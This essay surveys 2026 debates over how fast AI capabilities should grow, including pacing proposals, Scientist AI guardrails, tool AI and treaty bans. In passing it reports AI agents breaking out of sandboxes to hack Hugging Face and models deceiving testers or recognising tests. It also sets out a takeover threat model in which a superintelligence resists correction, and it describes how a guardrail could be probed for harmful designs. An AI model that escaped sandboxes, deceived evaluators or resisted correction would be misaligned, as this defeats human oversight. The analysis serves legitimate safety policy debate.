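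The argument that researchers need capable systems to study how they fail is a good reply to anyone who would have stopped AI development in 2015. It supports continued growth less clearly today. Current models already find security flaws, work for hours without supervision and sometimes deceive their testers, so researchers would have plenty to study if capabilities stood still for a year. Stronger systems will presumably fail in new ways that can't be studied until those systems exist. That is a reason to build them, but also to spend longer on each generation before training the next. Wider access for outside researchers would also help, and it requires no new capability. The argument concerns general abilities such as planning, and it gives little support to adding knowledge of weapons.

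### Rivals who would carry on

Perhaps the most influential political argument for expansion is that if careful developers stop, worse ones will take the lead. In September 2026, after several AI executives called for a coordinated slowdown, President Trump rejected the idea, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). His former AI adviser David Sacks had put the US lead over China at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Amodei favours slowing down, but he calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable and says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

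Sacks's estimate helps show how strong the argument is. A country with a six-month lead could spend several months on safety work and still be ahead, as long as its rival didn't speed up. The argument is therefore strong against one country stopping alone for years, but weak against a short delay. It loses most of its force if the rivals slow down together. A joint slowdown would be hard to arrange and verify, though in his November essay Amodei welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents.

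The argument also leaves out the leader's effect on its rivals, which copy published methods and train on stronger models' outputs. Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, and says that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that recklessness wins races. Among companies developing self-driving cars, they note, the cautious Waymo did well, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its unit. They also don't expect governments to compete by tolerating accidents, since a country's own citizens suffer most of them. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no comparable race over nuclear power. They concede that social media went differently, because particular harms are hard to trace to particular products. Their analysis leaves out military AI,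 which many people who make the argument from rivals have in mind. Their point about governments would also fail for an AI system that escaped control, since the damage might not stay in the country that built it.

A rival's lead matters most in cyberattack, weapons and AI research, while a better AI tutor or translator built in China threatens nobody. So the argument for keeping up with rivals mainly supports growth in the fields where misuse would do the most damage, the same fields that supporters of selective growth most want to hold back. Governments could develop some of those abilities in restricted systems without putting them into products for the public.

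### Risk as a matter of choice

Amodei's November essay gives a more general reason to continue developing AI. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well they are tested. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero.

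He also explains how one company's choices might spread to others. When recruits choose Anthropic over other firms, it asks them to tell those firms which responsible practice persuaded them. After a few such conversations, he says, the other firms take more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, and admits that commercial pressure in the other direction is very real.

The risk from AI is not a fixed probability, which is an objection to fatalism as well as optimism. But someone deciding whether to support the next model still has to estimate how likely developers are to choose well. That estimate has to cover every developer with a sufficiently powerful system, because one careless company could cause a disaster even if a dozen others were careful. A recruiting advantage may persuade other firms to copy inexpensive practices, but it is less likely to persuade them to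 hold back a profitable product. Developers also choose how fast to proceed, which affects the risk, and Amodei himself now concludes that they should slow down, though not stop. His argument supports building AI under certain conditions, and it applies equally to selective and broad growth.

### Opposition to any slowdown

Other prominent figures see no need to slow down. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip company Nvidia, advised, "Run as fast as you can", according to the report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He thinks companies should simply wait to release each product until they know it is safe. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also rejects a coordinated slowdown, on the grounds that each company already has its own reasons to be careful, including legal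 liability. Sacks's position is less clear. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", but *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he invited the two companies to slow down on their own. He objects to their requests for an antitrust waiver and a government approval process, and prefers to rely on product liability.

Liability works best when a harm is limited and traceable, as when a court makes a company pay for a leaked database. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and the threat of bankruptcy does little to deter a firm from risking damage far greater than its assets.

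The computer scientist Yann LeCun told journalists in Seoul that an AI takeover belongs in science fiction, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (Park, 2026). LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, said that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. He expects progress to come gradually across many fields, and therefore doesn't expect any system to suddenly become powerful enough to rule humanity. He also thinks that with proper standards, AI development can be safer than building jets.

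LeCun's exceptions, mathematics and software, are large ones. AI has advanced furthest in these fields, and they matter a great deal for breaking into computers and for building the next generation of AI. Gradual progress gives people time to react, but that helps only if they use it. If LeCun is right that AI in other fields mostly repeats what people know, then Amodei's virtual biologist is a long way off, and so is much of the benefit that would justify hurrying.

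In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes LeCun as saying that the agents did what people had asked of them and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable", which may well be true, although OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies, did not prevent this one.

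## The case for expanding some kinds of knowledge and not others

An AI system that can design vaccines and one that can design viruses both know a great deal of biology, but only the first makes people safer. Supporters of selective growth therefore think that what AI systems learn, and in what order, matters more than how much they know. Some want to choose by subject, so that systems learn protective knowledge before dangerous knowledge, which mainly limits misuse. Others would let a system learn almost anything but build it without goals of its own, which mainly limits the risk of losing control of it.

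### Protective technologies first

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in a 2002 paper on existential risks. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for governments, companies and research funders. They observe that most attempts at responsible innovation aim to improve one technology at a time, although one technology can also reduce the risk from another. They cite climate policy as a precedent, since governments have reduced the harm from coal partly by promoting cleaner energy.

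Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues want to advance three kinds of technology ahead of the dangerous ones. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect people from a harm. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less likely to go wrong. Substitutes, such as solar panels, provide the same benefit with less risk. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), a peer-reviewed version of their paper, adds that it may sometimes be right to halt a dangerous technology rather than only delay it.

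### Vaccines and detection before virus design

Suppose that in five years AI will let a skilled amateur design a dangerous virus, but that cheap detection and fast vaccines are eight years away. People would be exposed during the three-year gap. Governments could close it by delaying the ability to design viruses by three years, by getting the defences ready three years sooner, or by a combination of the two. Delaying both by three years would not help, because the gap would stay the same.

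Faster progress in every field might help. If virus design is five years away and the defences are eight, doubling the speed of all research would shrink the gap from three years to eighteen months. This is a fair point in favour of broad growth, but it assumes that defences consist only of research. They also require building vaccine factories and installing air filters, which AI may not speed up as much.

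Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, imagines such defences in *d/acc* (2025). In his scenario, set in 2042, scientists detect most outbreaks early by monitoring waste water. When a new virus gets through, pocket air testers can detect it a day after scientists identify its genetic sequence, and hospitals expect instructions for making a vaccine within weeks. Most people rely on indoor air filters. About 60% also wear a mask when a tester detects the virus and stay at home if they are infected, and the disease is gone within two months.

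Several modest defences can together stop an outbreak that none of them would stop alone. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, filters halve that number, and 60% of infected people stay at home and infect nobody. Each case then leads to an average of 0.6 new ones, so 100 cases fall to less than one after ten rounds of infection. Without the filters, each case leads to 1.2 new ones, and the 100 cases grow to about 620. With only the filters, each case leads to 1.5 new ones.

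These defences work against natural diseases too, and nobody needs to guess who might attack.

### Defensive accelerationism

Buterin calls his approach *d/acc*, in which "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that are better for protecting people than for attacking them, provided they don't concentrate power. His examples include physical protection, medicine, computer security and tools that help people judge what is true. He set out the approach in a 2023 essay, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a pro-technology manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen.

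Buterin thinks defence and freedom depend on each other. Where attack is easy, people live under constant threat until somebody offers protection and then stays in charge for good. He therefore rejects the kind of constant surveillance Bostrom imagined. A central authority can also make mistakes on a huge scale, and he complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that COVID spreads through the air. For AI, he favours tools over highly autonomous agents, followed by closer links between people and machines through brain-computer interfaces.

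The startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by the essay, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his plan came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that it would suit a world with fifty years to prepare, but human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. In that case, speeding up good technologies wouldn't be enough, and governments would also have to slow down dangerous ones. In his 2025 update, he largely accepts this. He would start by making people legally liable for harm, including the owners of any equipment an AI hacks into, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips might run only if three international bodies approved them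 every week.

These proposals bring him much closer to the people who want to slow AI down. He also acknowledges that liability wouldn't restrain armed forces, which he thinks are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

### AI services and tool AI

Engineers could try to get AI's benefits without the danger of a rogue agent by not building such an agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes general intelligence as a collection of *AI services*, rather than the single goal-pursuing mind imagined in most earlier writing on superintelligence. Each service does a particular task with limited resources in a limited time. A superhuman translator, for example, would need to know a lot of history, science and law, but it would stop when it finished the document. Other services could carry out AI research, so even rapid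 progress wouldn't require one system that ran everything.

This would keep the abilities and remove the long-term goal. A system that stops after each job has much less reason to gather money or resist being switched off. But a criminal could still order a harmful service, and someone could combine harmless services into something dangerous.

The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre want developers to build *tool AI*. Both helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. AlphaFold excels at one task and doesn't act on its own, while a self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. Developers could keep improving both without producing a system that is strong in all three. This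 approach would do most to prevent loss of control. It would also leave society without the general virtual biologist that Amodei's hopes for medicine depend on, unless people kept that system under close direction.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio has the most detailed plan for a system that knows a lot but has no goals. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he argued that an AI becomes highly dangerous when it has both the ability to kill people and the goal of doing so. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) therefore try to separate the two in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They build on Tegmark's work and divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the ways a system can act on the world. Their proposed *Scientist AI* would have as much intelligence as possible, very few affordances and no goals.

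One part of the system would produce theories that explain the available data. Another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. A medical researcher could ask how likely a protein is to cause a disease and use the answer to plan an experiment.

Scientist AI would also average over competing theories. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one predicts that a proposed action will cause a disaster and the other predicts no harm. Ordinary training can leave a model confident in either theory. Scientist AI should report a 50% chance of disaster, which is a good reason not to act. This makes it suitable as a *guardrail*, a system that checks what another AI proposes to do and blocks anything too risky.

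Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build Scientist AI, and its researchers published a formal safety argument in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes two changes to how developers train AI. An ordinary model learns to imitate text by people who have ambitions and sometimes lie. If a text called a drug safe, Scientist AI would instead learn that its author said so, and would have to estimate separately whether the drug is safe. Its training would also never reward it for the effects of its answers. A system rewarded whenever its election forecasts came true might learn to publish forecasts that influenced voters. Scientist AI would gain nothing by doing this, because it would learn only from a fixed set of data.

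The main theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous system:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

For each level of fit to the training data, some share of the possible systems is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the factor by which training could increase it. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous system would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a system could cause the disasters they consider only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards such coordination.

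The argument depends on what R and C would be in a real system, and LawZero has so far proposed experiments to test its assumptions. The paper lists requirements for labelling the training data but doesn't supply a finished method.

Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only hidden goals that the system develops itself, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be right about hidden goals, but misuse is different, because an attacker would benefit from a more accurate prediction of which virus will spread.

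### Turning a tool into an agent

Critics of tool AI object that anyone could turn a knowledgeable tool into an agent with a short program. The program would repeatedly query the tool about what someone pursuing a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer and report the result back. Bengio and colleagues describe this procedure themselves and accept that users might do it by accident or on purpose. They also mention that users could ask for help with biological weapons or propaganda.

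Bengio and colleagues reply that a second copy of Scientist AI could check each question and answer, and withhold any answer too likely to cause harm. That would help while LawZero or another careful organisation ran the system, but not after the model's weights were made public. Bengio and colleagues agree that technical measures aren't enough and also call for laws and treaties.

Scientist AI would still be an improvement. An agent built this way would have its goal written in a program that an inspector could read, rather than hidden among billions of parameters. People would be less likely to build a dangerous agent unknowingly, though someone could still build one deliberately.

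### Overlapping knowledge

Sometimes defence and attack depend on the same discovery, so nobody can advance the defence first. Predictions of how a virus is likely to mutate, for example, would help both vaccine designers and attackers.

But the overlap varies widely. Air filters and waste-water monitoring protect people without teaching anyone to make a virus, so a government can promote them with little worry. Buterin points out that protective research often has other benefits. Research into how COVID persists in the body may help explain Alzheimer's disease, and solar panels with batteries provide both clean energy and emergency power. A society that put protection first might therefore give up less progress than it seems.

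General-purpose models learn thousands of subjects together, which makes it harder to choose what they know. Drexler wrote his 2019 report before such models became the usual starting point for new AI products. In his more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he expects developers to move knowledge out of a model's parameters and into explicit stores that they can update. If they do, a company could give a medical service the pharmacology it needs and leave out the virology. Today developers mainly filter data and restrict who can use certain abilities.

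The two kinds of selective growth can also conflict. A guardrail needs some knowledge of biological weapons to recognise plans for one, so a developer who removes that knowledge may weaken the guardrail. But if the knowledge stays, someone with unlimited access to the guardrail could submit one design after another and keep those it rated most harmful. A developer could limit this by hiding the ratings and watching for suspicious series of queries.

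### Predicting which knowledge will be dangerous

Selective growth requires somebody to judge in advance what is dangerous, and the history of science gives little reason to think people can do this reliably. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that people can sometimes anticipate a technology's effects and sometimes change its timing. They add that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. Climate policy again supports them, since cleaner energy still helps after two centuries of burning coal. That example is much less reassuring for a technology that could cause a catastrophe within weeks of its discovery.

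However, developers can hold back a few subjects that experts already worry about, such as how to make viruses more contagious, and allow the rest without sorting all knowledge into safe and dangerous. They will miss some dangers, but broad growth would let those through as well. The difficulty of predicting which knowledge is dangerous is therefore a poor reason to prefer broad growth to selective growth. It is a better reason to slow down, especially for someone who thinks nobody has yet identified the worst dangers.

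### The demand for general agents

Most customers would rather have an AI that does a job than one that estimates probabilities. Drexler's services would do jobs, and a reliable service might suit many companies better than an unpredictable agent. But someone who wants to get rich would pay a lot for a system they could just tell to make money, so some demand for open-ended agents would remain.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast in 2026, says this demand was, until recently, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI. Bengio now believes he can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If he is right, the objection is much weaker. But the July safety argument doesn't cover agents built on the predictor, so the commercially attractive version still needs its own safety case.

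LawZero can also sell Scientist AI to people who use other companies' agents. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (November 2026), it will first be used to monitor systems such as Claude and Gemini and block harmful actions. Governments can support work that the market neglects. In September, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that he was "very confident" people could build AI without hidden goals.

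LawZero has no working products yet and plans to demonstrate its first in 2027. Wiblin reports that critics worry Scientist AI will come too late to matter, because the leading models are improving so fast and cost so much to match. The concern is serious because Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. Their short-term plan is to adapt an existing frontier model, which would be much quicker than training a new one from scratch. But that model would already have learned by imitating people, which is one of the main things Scientist AI is meant to avoid.

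## The case for slowing or stopping broad capability growth

Some people who want AI to advance more slowly call for a worldwide ban that could last for decades, while others want companies to spend more time on safety before they build stronger models. Most advocates of a slowdown think choosing which subjects a model learns isn't enough, because they worry mainly about general ability, including skill at AI research.

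### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for a ban

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, will kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like today's methods. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

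Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can reward good behaviour in training but can't write goals into a model, and that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes. Our ancestors evolved a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, but people later used technology to make sucralose, which satisfies that taste and supplies almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's wants to be just as loosely related to what its developers rewarded. The agent that ran to the coin's old location had a simple version of this problem.

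Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach after being switched off or retrained. A superintelligence with unintended goals would therefore resist correction. It would also have its own uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, even if it didn't hate anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how it would win a conflict with humans. Someone who plays a top chess program can't predict its moves either, but can safely predict that the program will win.

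They also think people will get only one attempt. Developers can test their methods on systems too weak to escape, but the methods must then work on the first system strong enough to escape, which may behave differently. Engineers have a similar problem with a space probe, which they can test for years on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch.

The comparison with evolution is disputable because evolution has no foresight, whereas developers test a model repeatedly and change its training when they dislike the results. This is more like breeding dogs, and people have bred dogs that are reliably friendly. But unlike a dog in a breeding programme, a model may recognise that it is being tested. The argument also requires more than a slight mismatch between intended and actual goals, since a system that cared about people imperfectly might still leave them with plenty. The sucralose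 example illustrates how a small mismatch could grow, but not how often one would become fatal.

Whether people get only one attempt depends on how suddenly AI improves. If it improves gradually, developers will see partial failures first, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They will have much less chance to learn from such failures if a system goes from manageable to overwhelming within months.

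Someone who thinks each of the four steps (unintended goals, resistance, victory and no second attempt) is 80% likely if the earlier ones hold should consider the conclusion about 41% likely, well short of the certainty in the book's title. This person should reject Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence but could still support much of their remedy.

They want that severe remedy to take the form of an international treaty, under which anyone owning more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024, roughly what one server holds, would have to accept international monitoring. Publishing research into more efficient AI methods would be illegal, and governments would have to be willing to use force to destroy an illegal data centre. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which outlines four possible futures for AI governance, describes a more gradual route. Countries would first build an "off switch", the technical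 and legal ability to monitor and restrict AI, which could later lead to a halt. Someone who isn't yet convinced that a halt is necessary could support building the switch, though governments might misuse that much control over computing.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

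The demand for consensus puts the burden of proof on developers rather than their critics, just as a drug company has to show that a new drug is safe enough to sell. So a person who finds Yudkowsky and Soares unconvincing could still sign if they believe that nobody has yet shown superintelligence to be safe.

But drug companies can test a new drug on a few volunteers. A prohibition on development would rule out the equivalent trial, leaving only theory and experiments on weaker systems, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider inadequate evidence. Scientists may never agree about a system that nobody has built, so the prohibition could become permanent. Supporters can answer that nobody should build something this powerful unless it can be shown to be safe.

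The demand for public support is about consent, since a failure would also harm people who had no say in the decision. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the institute released with the statement, 64% said developers should never build superhuman AI or should wait until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Answers to such questions depend heavily on wording, and Americans can't consent for everyone else. Still, the result is evidence against any company's claim that it is racing to superintelligence because the public wants it.

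The statement would still allow a great deal of growth, because it would prohibit only superintelligence. According to its introduction, AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. However, it includes no test that regulators could use to decide when a system is superintelligent. Models that solve famous problems in mathematics still fall below an employer's standard in ordinary research work, so a single line between human and superhuman ability may be hard to draw.

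### What existing models already offer

A related argument is that people could get much of AI's benefit from the models they already have. *Current AI Models Seem Sufficient for Low-Risk, Beneficial AI* is a forum post, probably from early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. It gives tutoring, search and digital media as examples of what the models of the time could do for billions of people once they became cheaper to run. Those models also seemed very unlikely to take over the world, so the post tentatively favours careful deployment, with reservations about speeding up riskier AI.

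If developers had stopped there, people would still have had useful chatbots. They would not have had AI's recent discoveries in mathematics or its help in finding security flaws, but AI agents would not have broken into Hugging Face either. Someone could have made the same argument in any year about the models that existed then. As models improve, hospitals and schools have more unused ability to draw on, which strengthens part of the argument, but the claim that existing models are safe becomes weaker. For someone who hopes for Amodei's virtual biologist, most of the benefit is still to come.

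### Amodei's case for pacing

For years, even people who feared that AI would cause human extinction tended to dismiss slowing it down, according to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Some preferred to build a safe system before anyone else built a dangerous one. By 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were themselves proposing to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he changed his mind about a pause. When people proposed one in 2023, he questioned what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people significantly, so he compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He describes today's models as an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they gained even a year or two before models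 reached critical levels of capability and used that time to advance alignment.

He gives two reasons for acting now. AI has begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. And the Hugging Face break-in convinced him that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

Amodei proposes three steps, which needn't happen in strict order:

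1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

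Amodei went further in November, when he outlined a law with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejects a pause but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) says he thinks Amodei is sincere but distrusts the plan. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and would benefit from every part of the plan. He expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. A leading company's self-interest is a good reason to let somebody else set the limits, though it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea.

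In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticises Amodei for asking too little. He says Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that competent developers with moderate caution can make the risk very small. If even the best company's safety work is "woefully inadequate", as Mowshowitz believes, getting other companies to copy it won't be enough.

### Whether progress is accelerating

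How urgent it is to slow capability growth depends partly on whether AI is speeding up its own development. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on the company's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's capability scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This main estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

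METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the current acceleration, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. If that guess is right and Anthropic's models are improving at the estimated 1.9 times the old rate, they would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI assistance. The 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9 estimate.

OpenAI's data also point to a sharp acceleration. They concern *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of a text with N pieces, then:

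log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln pᵢ

Perplexity is e raised to this number. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. A model's log-perplexity straight after pretraining is also called its pretraining loss.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. This doesn't mean AI became useful seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, and the faster trend covers less than a year.

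Progress can also accelerate when people find a better method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A new method could explain part of the 2026 acceleration too. The earlier acceleration also means that METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with an already fast period.

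METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, according to Bot Mutiny. It suggests that the estimate including other developers' models may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica notes, so the result may not hold for more complex work.

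METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI is probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and perhaps at other leading companies, but nobody knows by how much, or whether it also speeds up work whose success is hard to check.

AI may speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because researchers can automatically score a model's answer to a programming problem but have no comparable test for whether its good behaviour is sincere. If it does, faster progress would leave safety further behind.

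A company may also be slow to recognise the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

### Proposals for setting the pace

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies AI's future, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its later paper, *How to pace the US frontier*, argues that the US government could act alone and require American companies to slow down now with almost no preparation, though preparing would make this cheaper and more effective.

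Regulators could limit how low a model's perplexity can go, restrict the search for better training methods, make companies wait before deploying a finished model, or move computing power from capabilities research to other work.

Slowing capabilities research requires a definition of what counts as capabilities research. Counting everything an AI company does would be simple but would restrict safety research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would exclude some safety work, narrow product development and outside customers' use of models from the definition. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let companies relabel work that speeds up AI as exempt.

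OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques draw on abilities a model gained by learning to predict an enormous amount of text. He suggests that companies agree on limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other measurements. They would cross each limit only after reaching a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

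A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

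Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good outputs. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). A cap on loss would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

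Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that also holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies under a cap would put more effort into everything it didn't cover.

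Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that gave every letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity, but it could still be brilliant without using that letter. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give this example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* and warn that subtler tricks would be harder to spot. They also think existing pre-trained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with later training alone. They still support a limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could later add the further limits they think a lasting slowdown will need.

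### Rivals during a slowdown

A country that slows down alone faces a serious problem if a rival keeps working, and Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this only by requiring a treaty that covers everyone. For a short slowdown, the size of the lead and its value both matter. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, it is unclear why the United States would still control it.

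The leader can also protect its position by restraining its rivals. Mowshowitz supports three American bills aimed at restraining China's AI development, and agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But a slowdown needs good security, because a rival might steal discoveries that American companies had made but were not allowed to use.

### Progress that builds up during a pause

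If companies stop training larger models but chip factories keep running, the first model after the pause can be much larger than the last one before it. If available computing power doubled every year, developers would have four times as much after a two-year pause, and improvements that would have come in steps could arrive together. Better training methods can also build up during the pause. Researchers call such unused potential an *overhang*.

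Suppose AI would normally advance one level a year, from level 1 now to a dangerous level 3 in two years. A cap holds it at level 1 for a year, and it then advances at one and a half levels a year because of the overhang. It reaches level 3 after two years and four months, so the one-year cap delays the danger by only four months. Researchers get an extra year with level 1 models, but the move from level 2 to level 3 takes eight months instead of twelve. That gives them less time to study the models from which they would probably learn most about the danger.

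Larsen and colleagues accept that nearly every method of slowing AI creates some overhang, but argue that the overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the added time does good. It would help to lift the limits gradually, and to restrict the search for better training methods as well as the training of large models. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would prevent much of the overhang by limiting research and unmonitored computing, but would need far more intrusive enforcement.

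### How to use the extra time

Extra time may be less useful early in AI development than later. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause doesn't give people the most time at the levels of capability where they need it. It proposes layered limits on computing power for AI research, which governments could adjust as the danger changed, and a tax on deploying sufficiently capable models.

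Amodei's 2023 question applies to this choice too. Slowing down is most useful when models are capable enough to show how they might fail but people can still correct them. Nobody knows exactly when that period will end, so waiting for the best moment could mean missing it. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic because they doubt that lessons from controllable models will carry over to superintelligence. They think a year or two of research on controllable models would be far too little.

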